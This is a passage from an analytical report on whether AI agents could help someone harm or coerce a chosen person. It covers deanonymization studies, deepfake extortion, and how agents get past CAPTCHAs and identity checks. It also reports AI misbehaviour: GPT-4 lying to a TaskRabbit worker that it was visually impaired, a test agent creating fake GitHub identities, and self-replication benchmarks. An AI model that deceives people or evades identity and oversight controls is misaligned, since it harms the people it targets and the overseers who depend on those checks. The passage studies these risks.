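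He didn't choose his victims in advance, however. The agent scanned thousands of possible entry points, and he attacked organisations that turned out to be vulnerable. An attacker whose method works on one organisation in 100 will find victims somewhere, as a mass scammer does, but a man who needs the records of one particular school has only a 1% chance of getting them. His chances improve if he will accept any secret about the teacher from any source. If 20 organisations hold sensitive records about her, and he has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each, he has about an 18% chance of breaking into at least one. These percentages are invented, but they show why a person's exposure depends partly on institutions that she can't inspect or protect.

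An attacker might also find that someone else has already stolen the material. Anthropic describes a user of a Russian-speaking hacking forum who had Claude analyse data that malicious software had copied from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites they visited and built profiles of their interests and habits. It only analysed the stolen data, and the profiles covered whoever happened to have an infected computer. Easier profiling would make such collections more useful to someone targeting a particular person, provided that person's data was included.

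### What people give away in public

Public writing is different because the attacker doesn't have to break in anywhere. Staab and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that language models can infer personal details from ordinary posts on online forums, such as where a writer probably lives. They observed that the models weren't necessarily better at this than people. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, but investigating most people isn't worth the time it would take.

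Someone who has inferred a person's attributes may still not know who she is. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could connect a pseudonymous account to a named person. In most of their tests, they took people who had openly linked two accounts, removed the link and everything else that directly identified them, and checked whether a model could match the two accounts. The model could decline to answer. In the table, recall is the share of people the model matched correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that were right.

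| What the model had to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The person behind an account on Hacker News, a technology forum (338 people) | 67% | 90% |
| The person behind a Reddit account (two smaller groups) | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| The scientist behind a partly redacted interview (33 people) | 27% | 82% |
| The Hacker News account of a named person, among about 89,000 accounts (987 people) | 45% | 99% |
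| A user's posts in some Reddit film communities, given the same user's posts in another (9,781 people) | 2.8% | 99% |

In the tests that started from an account and searched the open web, each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. In the test that started from a name, the new method had a recall of 45%, compared with 0.1% for an older matching method that used no language model.

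That test is the closest to the teacher's case, because the man knows who she is and wants to find out whether she has ever written something under another name that would embarrass her in front of the school. Her risk depends heavily on how much she has written. In the film test, at 90% precision, the model matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

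Several features of the experiments make the attacker look more capable than he would be in practice. People who link their forum account to their professional profile have made little effort to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, so recall would probably be lower among people who want to stay anonymous. An attacker with one target also couldn't reproduce some of their best results. In another test, with 10,000 candidate profiles, they identified a third of the users at 99% precision, but the method compares guesses about many users with one another, and they say it isn't feasible against a single person.

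Everyone named in the table also had an account to find, but the man can't know whether the teacher has one. Suppose only one person in 20 does, and the model makes wrong guesses about everyone at the same rate as in the test. At the setting where 99% of its answers were right in the test, about 83% would now be right. At a looser setting, which had 90% precision and 55% recall in the test, fewer than a third would be right. An attacker using the stricter setting could therefore still trust most of his matches, but one using the looser setting would often confront the teacher with somebody else's posts. If he sent them to the school instead, she would have to prove that she didn't write them.

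Correctly matching a pseudonym to a teacher gives an attacker leverage only if she used it to write something she needs to keep from the people around her, such as complaints about her pupils or an account of an illness. A model can search ten years of her posts for the most damaging sentence, but many people have never written anything damaging enough to use against them. The interviewed scientists had mostly talked about how they use AI in their work, so even those the model identified may have had little to fear from exposure.

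### Fabricated material

If the teacher has no secret, the man can use an AI program to make an explicit picture of her from a school photograph, without access to her email or anything she has written. The picture may give him as much power over her as a true secret would, depending on what he wants from her.

An extortion threat is worth roughly what the victim would save by giving in. Suppose publication would do a teacher £20,000 worth of harm if everyone believed the material, and paying would cut the chance of publication from 50% to 20%. If the material is real and people are 90% likely to believe it, paying saves her an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × £20,000, or £5,400. If it is fake and people are only 30% likely to believe it, paying saves her £1,800. A fake also gives her less reason to think that paying will end the matter, since anyone with her photograph can make another. If paying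 cut the chance of the fake being published only from 50% to 40%, it would save her £600.

Fakes could also weaken threats that use real material. Once parents and head teachers have seen enough generated pictures, a woman whose real pictures have leaked can say that they are fake too. If this halved the chance that people believed either the real secret or the fake, the real secret would be worth £2,700 to the extortionist and the fake £900. People can check an affair by asking those involved, and a bank record by asking the bank, so such secrets should keep most of their force, while a lone photograph or recording should lose more.

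This arithmetic assumes that the victim is calm and that the harm depends on people believing the material. Neither assumption holds for sexual images. A frightened teenager with an hour to decide doesn't estimate probabilities. Pupils can also humiliate a teacher with a picture they all know is fake, and denying it doesn't stop them. Fabricated images may therefore keep much of their power to coerce or humiliate even when hardly anyone is deceived.

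Good data on this kind of extortion are scarce. About 2% of the extortion complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. Threats with generated images plausibly made up no more than that share, since a victim who never posed for a picture would know it was fake and could say so in her complaint. The share would be smaller still because the 2% also includes other uses of AI, such as cloned voices. However, shame may keep many victims of sexual threats from complaining at all. Losses per complaint were about a fifth higher in the AI-related cases than in extortion overall, but a few large payments can shift such an average, so this is weak evidence about whether AI-related threats extract more or less money.

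Most extortionists evidently still did not use fakes in 2025, perhaps partly because they can often trick victims into sending real pictures.

The man who wants the teacher sacked needs no threat at all if a fake reaches people who will act on it.

### What still depends on prior access

For real secrets, the chance of getting leverage over a chosen person is the product of three chances: that a damaging secret exists, that the attacker can get the data containing it, and that he recognises it there. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the man, so his total chance is 2%. A model that never missed anything would raise that to 5%. A former partner who still has the teacher's old phone already has the data, so the second chance is 1 and the same model would raise his total from 20% to 50%. These figures are also invented, but the experiments of Carlini and colleagues support the underlying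 assumption that reading the data is the step AI has made easier.

Because the teacher's posts are public, a stranger has roughly the same access to them as the former partner. The hours it would take to search the posts and connect them to her used to protect her, but that protection has largely gone for people who write a great deal online under thinly disguised identities. To get secrets that exist only in private messages, medical files or someone's memory, the stranger still needs a break-in, a leak or a person who will talk. The 2025 extortion case shows that an agent can help with break-ins, though so far only against whoever happened to be vulnerable.

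An agent may also have access because the target granted it. The executive in Anthropic's test was exposed because his company had let an AI read its email, and a teacher who connects an assistant to her own inbox is exposed in the same way. The assistant can then read more private material about her than a stranger could easily steal. The man gains from this only if he can take control of the assistant or the account it runs on, but an assistant that turned against her would already have the material.

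## Do identity checks, account rules and payment controls stop AI agents?

The teacher's own assistant already has access to her inbox, but an agent working for a stranger needs an email or social media account to reach her. It also needs a way to pay if it is going to buy anything or hire anyone. Companies run checks before they provide most of these. The checks vary in what they establish about the account holder and in whether any law requires them.

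| Control | What it ties an account to | Who must run it by law |
|---|---|---|
| Email or social media sign-up | A mailbox | Nobody, in general |
| Code sent to a phone | A working phone number | Nobody, in general, though some countries make phone companies identify buyers |
| Test meant to tell humans from machines | Nothing, though a pass suggests that a person was present | Nobody |
| Document and face check | An official document and a matching face | Banks and some other regulated firms, as one way of identifying customers |
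| Bank onboarding | A legal name, date of birth and address | Banks, under money-laundering law |
| Card and transfer monitoring | The account's usual behaviour | Banks and payment firms |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | A secret key | Nobody, if people hold the key themselves; exchanges in most large markets must identify customers |

A company that chooses its own checks has a reason to keep them light, because strict checks can drive away honest customers. A bank has less choice, because it can face large fines for opening accounts without knowing whose they are.

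### Accounts and phone numbers

An agent that can use a browser can easily open an account that requires only an email address. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent in a cybersecurity test created several fake identities on the live GitHub service, where programmers share code, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

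Many platforms also text a code to a phone number. Sellers have responded by keeping thousands of SIM cards and charging customers for the codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 and the cost of 10,000 accounts at those prices.

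| Country of the phone number | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also vary by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

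A purchase doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Platforms have learned to block virtual numbers, so much of the difference came from whether the supplier used those or physical SIM cards. If each attempt cost the American average of 26 cents, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first supplier and at most 29 cents from the second.

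These prices matter to a spammer buying 10,000 accounts, who would pay almost fifty times as much in Japan as in Britain, but they hardly matter to someone who wants to ruin one teacher. He might want five accounts to pose as worried parents, which would cost 50 cents in Britain and about $25 in Japan. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade. Even if the law raised British prices tenfold, his five accounts would cost $5.

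He also has his own phone, but the police could trace a number registered in his name, so he pays to avoid using one. The fake accounts don't get him into the parents' group chat either, because the person who runs it decides whom to admit and may ask him which child is his.

### Tests meant to tell humans from machines

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as retyping distorted letters or picking out the pictures of an animal. Websites put them in front of sign-up, login and checkout pages. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of modern CAPTCHA, and every agent scored well below the 93.3% that people achieved.

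That result was soon out of date. By early 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved one familiar picture puzzle every time. On a harder one, which asks the user to swap two tiles to complete a row, models succeeded 80% to 90% of the time.

Websites can make the test harder by checking how the user reached the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in a simulated browser. Eight of those kinds also had a version that recorded clicks and drags, and rejected a correct answer if the recorded actions didn't fit a proper solution. The table compares the two versions for those eight kinds.

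| Model | Answer correct | Answer correct and actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Checking the actions cut the best model's pass rate by almost three quarters, and a different model then ranked first. An agent with a 45% pass rate has an 83% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries, so whether the check keeps it out depends on how many tries a website allows. The 45% is an average, and pass rates varied widely between puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90% of the time on a puzzle about rearranging a board but 12.5% of the time on a jigsaw, where three tries would give it only a 33% chance. Song and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the full bot detection of real websites, which may be stricter or laxer than their rules.

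Liu and colleagues instead designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around things agents do badly, such as following movement over time or dragging a piece to an exact spot. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in an average of 31 seconds. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to how the puzzles were selected, because Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash usually failed it in a pilot and people usually passed. But selection can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.2 wasn't used in it and still failed nearly every puzzle. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the history of CAPTCHAs gives little reason to expect any fixed set of puzzles to stop agents for long. Their software can generate unlimited new examples, which stops an agent from memorising answers but not from getting better at the skills the puzzles require.

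They also argue that the cost would ruin an attacker. GPT-5.2 cost about $3,122 to run, or at least $100 for each puzzle it solved. But Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 in total and solved 3.2% of the puzzles. If that total covered the main set of 519 puzzles, it solved about 17 of them at roughly 39 cents each, which would not ruin an attacker who wanted one account.

It would be easier anyway for the attacker to solve the CAPTCHA himself in half a minute and then hand the account to his agent. He could also pay someone to solve it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research that found CAPTCHA solvers charged as little as $1 per thousand. A CAPTCHA can therefore slow down a program without human help and make mass sign-ups more expensive, but it does very little to protect a chosen target from a human attacker.

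### Documents, faces and banks

Document checks are harder to bypass for a small sum of money. A customer typically photographs a passport or driving licence, then takes a photo or short video of their face, which the company compares with the photo on the document. This ties the account to a legal identity that a court could use.

AISI has tested whether agents can get through simulated checks of this kind. Its RepliBench tests measure skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without help, including passing a bank-style "know your customer" check and renting computing power from a cloud company. The original RepliBench paper, from April 2025, reported that models could rent computing power but struggled with the identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks with ten tries at each task.

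AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and staying there.

The 60% is an average over many tasks, so it isn't the rate at which models passed identity checks. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified, and that a real attempt would need several steps in a row to succeed without anyone noticing. Four steps with a 60% chance each would all succeed only 13% of the time. But these scores are from 2025 and were rising steeply, so current agents would probably do better.

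Results on commercial identity checks are much scarcer, because the companies that run them have little reason to publish their failures. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) advised standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust checks based on a selfie alone, given how well AI can fake a face. This is expert judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

Banks check new customers' documents and have a legal duty to identify them. An American bank, for example, must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and must then verify the customer's identity. An AI has none of these details. Other companies benefit from the bank's work when they ask for a card. A cloud provider that charges a bank card has at least an indirect link to someone a bank has identified.

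Onboarding checks establish who a customer is but reveal little about what they will do. Most money mules presumably passed these checks honestly, using their own faces and passports. An AI agent that can find a mule doesn't need to fool the bank about anyone's identity.

Monitoring is supposed to catch what onboarding misses. Banks compare each payment with the customer's usual behaviour, hold back those that look wrong and report suspicions to the authorities. British payment firms have had an extra incentive since October 2024, when new rules made them refund most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. But monitoring works best when a lot of money moves in an unusual direction. It has a fair chance of flagging the transfer of the teacher's savings, but a man who spends £300 over several weeks on software, online accounts and an errand or two looks like any other customer.

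A person or a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by generating a secret key, without asking a company for permission. This makes cryptocurrency the only way an AI can hold money without an identity. Exchanges must normally identify customers who sell coins for ordinary currency, so an AI agent would face an identity check at that point. It can avoid the check by paying people who accept cryptocurrency, but then it can buy fewer things. The payments also stay on a public record, so investigators can follow the coins from wallet to wallet and may learn a name when somebody cashes them in.

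### Agents with permission to pay

Most of these controls treat an automated customer as a likely fraudster. This is a problem for companies that want their customers' agents to book flights and order groceries, and the payment industry has begun to build approved ways for those agents to make purchases.

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that let AI agents pay by card, called Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay respectively. The cardholder first proves to her bank that she wants a particular agent to pay for her. The card network then issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent, and the cardholder can limit what the agent may spend. For each purchase, the network can see that an agent made it and whose card it used.

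Google's Agent Payments Protocol (September 2025) focuses on proving that the user consented. The user signs a digital record, called a mandate, that sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions. If she is present for the purchase, she signs another mandate for the exact goods and price. If she later denies ordering a £900 television, the shop and the bank can check whether she signed for it.

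Programs can pay more simply with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Under x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website answers a program's request with a price, the program sends the coins from its wallet, and the website delivers what the program requested. The program doesn't need a card or an account with the seller. This suits small purchases of data or computing power, but it also removes several points at which a seller would have learned who was buying.

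These arrangements protect the teacher best against a company's agent that misbehaves. An agent with permission to spend £50 at three named suppliers can't pay a stranger to visit her, even if its goal is to get her bad review taken down, and the records show which company gave it the permission. An AI with its own aims can't pay through the card schemes, because each token has to start with a cardholder whom a bank has checked. It might be able to pay with stablecoins if it could earn or steal some.

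Spending controls protect the payer from the agent. The man with the grudge is the payer and sets his own agent's limits, so the controls don't restrict him. He also doesn't have to use an approved scheme. He can make the purchases himself, which leaves the same trail as any card payment.

The card schemes make honest agents easier to trace, but they will do the same for dishonest agents only if shops start refusing agents that haven't registered. To refuse them, a shop must be able to tell an unregistered agent from a human customer, and CAPTCHAs are getting worse at this each year. A signed record of consent shows only that somebody with control of the cardholder's device or account approved the purchase. If that was a thief, the record wrongly identifies the victim as the person who approved it.

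A seller paid in stablecoins sees a wallet address instead of a name. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins in a suspect wallet, which gives authorities a power they lack over Bitcoin. But someone has to notice the payment and connect it to a crime first, and a freeze doesn't undo an errand a courier has already run.

### Personhood credentials

Puzzles no longer reliably separate people from machines, and passport checks, which still do, reveal users' identities to every website that requires them. Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 that included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a way for users to prove they are people without revealing anything else.

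A government or another trusted body would check somebody once, for instance in person or against a tax number, and give her a digital credential to keep on her phone. When a website asked whether she was human, the phone would answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows a statement to be true without disclosing anything beyond it. The system rests on two things that AI can't do, which are to turn up in person and to break modern cryptography. It has to meet two requirements:

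- The issuer gives each person at most one credential.
- The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, and nobody can link those pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

Together these would let a forum limit each person to one account and keep out banned members without learning their names. They would also make bot networks much harder to run, since the operator of 10,000 fake accounts would need 10,000 people's credentials instead of $1,000 worth of phone codes.

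The effect on the man would be smaller. He would get a credential like anyone else, so he could still post a false video once, or let his agent use the credential to post it. He would have trouble posing as five worried parents on one site, and he couldn't come back under a new name after a ban. The credential wouldn't help the teacher find out who he was, because its designers meant to make that impossible.

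Adler and colleagues list several risks of their proposal. People without papers or smartphones could lose access to services that demand a credential. Others might speak less freely if they didn't trust the promised privacy. Issuers and large websites could gain too much power, and attackers or mistakes could undermine the system. They want several issuers, so that no single body controls who counts as a person, but this loosens the first requirement. If five issuers each give one credential to everybody who qualifies, one person can hold five, unless websites accept only one issuer or the issuers find a way to compare lists.

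Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had raised related objections to proof-of-personhood systems in 2023, including that people might sell or rent out their IDs. A credential can prove that a person once collected it, but not that the same person is using it now. Issuers could make it harder to sell by binding it to a phone that requires its owner's face or fingerprint, but the owner could still unlock the phone and let an agent use it.

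No credential of this kind is in general use yet. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as an existing system close to their idea. They also point to the European Union's digital identity wallets, which member states must offer their citizens by the end of 2026. Those wallets are mainly for proving identity, though they can also disclose a single fact, such as the holder's age. The best-known private attempt is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which scans people's irises to make sure that nobody registers twice. Authorities in Spain and Kenya have ordered it to temporarily stop scanning because of concerns about the data.

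### What a person can lend an agent

An agent can get past almost every control above by using a human's identity. The operator can lend their own, a thief can supply a stolen one, or someone can be paid to stand in. On a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $13 for work involving fraudulent accounts or credentials, based on only eight advertisements, and $60 an hour for impersonating someone, based on only four.

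Borrowing one person's identity can help an AI agent more than a large gain in skill. Suppose a scheme needs a phone-verified account, rented computing power and a bank account, and an agent working alone has a 90%, 60% and 10% chance of getting them, respectively. It gets all three 5.4% of the time. If a person lends it a bank account, that rises to 54%, with no improvement in the agent. A better model with twice the chance of fooling the bank would get all three only 10.8% of the time. These odds are invented, but the gap between the easy checks and the hard one is realistic.

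This objection is nearly decisive in the case of the man and the teacher. Stricter checks can't lock the man out of services he is entitled to use, and he needs too few accounts for the price of fake ones to deter him. But the checks can force him either to use his own identity, which leaves records connecting him to the attack, or to buy or steal one, which adds a cost, a further crime and another person who may talk or notice.

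The objection is weaker when applied to other attackers. A gang that wants to defraud 10,000 people needs a steady supply of verified accounts, and it has to replace each one that a bank closes with another person's. An AI with its own aims can get email addresses and a cryptocurrency wallet alone, and perhaps phone-verified accounts, but in practice a bank account requires a person who is willing, deceived or robbed. A stolen account would work only until the victim or her bank noticed. To keep access for longer, the AI would have to persuade somebody to act for it and to keep doing so.

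## Can an AI agent hire people to act for it?

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-4 had persuaded a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA during a safety test. When the worker asked whether he was helping a robot, the model told him it was a person with poor eyesight. Retellings often left out the details of the test. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), for example, begins with GPT-4 going to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, as if the model had thought of this itself.

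ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and is now called METR, later published a fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 couldn't use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text.

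GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. But logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 decided to give this one to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it, so the researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker and made up the lie about its eyesight without help. It then gave him a five-star review and a 10% tip, but when it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher stopped the test there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

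The test showed that a 2023 model could write an advertisement, manage a worker and deflect an awkward question. It didn't show that the model could get an account or money, or would think of hiring anyone. In later tests, the group stopped helping agents that got stuck, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported that the agents completed only the easiest tasks. Current agents can use a browser themselves, so they no longer need that part of the help. The worker's behaviour is still informative, although he was only one person and the job looked harmless. He suspected he was dealing with a machine, asked about it and carried on once he had an answer.

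### A marketplace for agents

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can search for people, post tasks and pay for them. Early offers included $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Another task was to collect a parcel from a post office.

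Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine of the postings had come through programmatic channels, which let software post to the site without anyone filling in a web form. Two people independently looked for postings that suggested abuse and sorted them into six classes.

| Kind of task | Postings | Median offer |
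|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk or supplying credentials | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as somebody else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Checking places, people or facts | 12 | $10 |
| Following or commenting on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Joining financial sites through referral links | 5 | $4 |

The $25 price given for these tasks in Mehta and Deshkumar's abstract is the median for the whole site, and four of the six classes were cheaper. The six classes contain only 35 postings, but they report that seven simple screening rules flagged 52, of which 51 were abusive and one was harmless. They don't explain the extra 16. They wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same postings, so the single false alarm is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new ones. They accept that a careful poster could evade the rules.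 The rules would still have caught some blatant cases that stayed on the site, such as a request for 100 new email accounts.

Few of the suspicious postings concerned a chosen person. Seven of the twelve in the checking class were for phoning a public library about its opening hours, and another was for photographing a glacier. Two postings were closer to the teacher's case. One was for finding a named individual in San Francisco and contacting them in person. According to CzechCrunch's *Umělá inteligence si najímá lidi, jejími zaměstnanci chtějí být i Češi*, the other offered $25 for bringing a Pepsi to a particular person outside a club in Barcelona at 7:30 p.m. Delivering a drink is harmless, but a similar errand could bring a stranger to someone who doesn't want to be found.

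### How much hiring took place

There is little evidence that these postings led to work. Posters had marked 37 of the 303 as completed, but 35 of those show no worker slot filled. Mehta and Deshkumar claim that 97.4% of postings were filled or partly filled, but their own status table lists 168 as open and 50 as cancelled. They seem to have divided 295 filled worker slots by 303 postings. Since one posting can offer hundreds of slots, they should have divided by all 12,049 slots, which gives about 2.4%. Another of their tables gives 0.8%.

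Some posters may have been getting work done without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar think the 35 empty completions show that this is widespread. They may be right, but a poster who lost interest and closed the job would leave the same record.

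The median posting on the site drew 29 applications. CzechCrunch reports that more than 7,500 people applied for a job paying $10 for a five-second video of a waving hand. The man who posted it said his AI agent wanted the video and that he did not know why.

If that was true, an agent thought of the task and a human posted it. Conversely, a posting sent through a programmatic channel need not come from an autonomous agent. A person can write a short program that sends twenty postings without any AI, or can use an AI agent and approve each message before it goes out.

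Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation. One account made 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another set of postings asked for results to be sent to an address that worked only on the poster's own computer. This is good evidence that software was involved, but an ordinary script would leave the same signs as an agent making its own decisions. Five accounts made 49 of the 99 programmatic postings, so the total depends heavily on a few users. The total may also leave out some agents, because an agent using an ordinary browser would have looked like a human visitor. The number of postings by autonomous agents could therefore be higher or lower than 99.

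The workers could also hardly tell whether a poster was a human or an AI agent. The site's records labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who had used a programmatic channel.

### Reporters and workers on RentAHuman

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work through the site for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened when he applied for jobs instead. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The contact changed the meeting place while Rogers was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days.

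Adi's persistence cost its operator almost nothing, but it annoyed the person it was trying to hire. It is also unclear how much agents were doing on their own. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports Rogers's impression that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that an offer of $40 to collect a parcel in San Francisco went unfulfilled for days, even though RentAHuman then claimed about 392,000 workers. Only a fraction of them had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to be paid.

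The founders describe a busier site. Tani told Becher in March that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 February figure of 295 filled slots unless hiring rose steeply in three weeks or most of the work involved postings the researchers couldn't see. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 a month in recurring revenue after two weeks. But workers could buy a verified account for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 subscriptions would bring in that much even if nobody were hired.

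By October, AI agents still accounted for few of the postings. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports that the newspaper El País counted 779 postings, 676 labelled as posted by humans and 72 as posted by AI agents. Nobody outside the company can verify the labels. None of the four workers El País spoke to had been hired by an AI. The newspaper's English version, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes the platform's success as "symbolic for now". In early December, RentAHuman's website, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, about a thousand for every posting in the October count.

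This record supports the sceptics less than it appears to. To get a parcel delivered, an agent can use an ordinary courier firm or an odd-job site like the one GPT-4 used, rather than a website built for agents. Those firms complete such errands every day. RentAHuman's troubles mainly show that few people have wanted to hire through it, and they are poor evidence that an agent with a working account and a payment card can't get an errand done.

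### Violence and sabotage ordered from a distance

People already recruit strangers online to commit violence. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence as a service" for attacks that criminals order and others recruit somebody, often a teenager, to carry out. In April 2025, Europol and eight countries set up a task force against it, called GRIMM. In December, Europol reported 193 arrests in the task force's first six months. Police suspected 63 of those people of carrying out or planning violence, 84 of recruiting, 40 of helping in other ways and six of ordering the attacks.

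These figures show that people can be recruited remotely for violence. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many orders failed, and the arrests include people police caught before they hurt anyone. The number of suspected instigators may be small because intermediaries protect the people who give the orders, or because a few people order many attacks.

Recruiters were the largest group of suspects, at 44% of the total, and an AI agent might take over their job. Police would then have fewer people to arrest and question. But a human recruiter often belongs to a gang that can find a teenager who takes the money and does nothing. An agent could credibly threaten to do the same only if it was working for such a gang.

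A sabotage plot can succeed against a building and fail against a person. In March 2024, a group of men burned a warehouse in east London that held goods bound for Ukraine, causing about £1 million in damage. Dylan Earl, a British man then aged about 20, had organised the fire for Russia's Wagner Group, which he communicated with over Telegram, but he did not light it himself. He was also planning to have two businesses in Mayfair burned and their owner, a Russian critic of the Kremlin, kidnapped. Police arrested him before either happened, and in October 2025 a court jailed him for 17 years.

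The remote instructions led to a serious fire, but the plan against a chosen person failed. One case can't show that this is typical. Several of the local helpers went to prison with Earl, while the people who had instructed him from abroad weren't on trial. That arrangement would suit an AI with its own aims, which can't go to prison, better than a man living in the same country as his target, because the helpers' phones might lead police to him.

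### How a hired person can fail the attacker

An attacker who acts alone has to overcome only his own reluctance and clumsiness. By hiring someone, he adds another person's.

A hired person can refuse, but this seems to be a weak obstacle when the dishonesty is minor. Mehta and Deshkumar report that on RentAHuman, a job opening email accounts drew 87 applications, one helping with login codes drew 79, and one connected with impersonating somebody at work drew 72, all well above the site's median of 29. Another email-account posting drew only eight. Applying is free, so some applicants might have backed out on learning more, and some may have meant to cheat the poster. Still, the open signs of dishonesty evidently didn't deter everyone.

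Violence should put off many more people, but an attacker doesn't need most people to agree, and the GRIMM arrests show that recruiters find some who will. An agent could ask far more people than a human recruiter has time for, though this would also give far more people the chance to report it.

Those who agree may still do the job badly. They may go to the wrong place, arrive late or lose their nerve, and people who accept criminal work from a stranger are unlikely to be the most careful workers. An agent hiring someone for an assault also can't use public reviews to choose a person with a good record, as it could on a legal site. If the attempt fails, the target will be on her guard.

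Fraud is a particular risk for a remote client, because he can't watch the work. In 2016, Stephen Allwine, a Minnesota man, paid a dark web site thousands of dollars in bitcoin to have his wife murdered. The site was a scam. The FBI learned of the order and warned her, without knowing who had placed it. Allwine then killed her himself, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to life in prison. He had money, a plan and detailed knowledge of his target, but his attempt to hire a killer online failed. He could still kill her because he had access to her. A stranger in another country would have had to give up or find another intermediary.

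An agent could ask for proof before paying. RentAHuman holds the payment until the client approves the evidence, which is usually a photograph. This protects a client fairly well when the job is to photograph a shop, but less well when the job is criminal, partly because a dishonest worker can fake the evidence with an image generator, and partly because a cheated client can't ask the site or a court for help.

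The worst outcome for the attacker is that the hired person, or someone he tells, goes to the police. People don't always do so; a jury convicted one of Earl's acquaintances, for example, of failing to report what he knew about the Mayfair plot. But an attacker can't tell in advance which helpers will stay quiet, and some people who offer to commit crimes for strangers are undercover officers.

### Splitting the job

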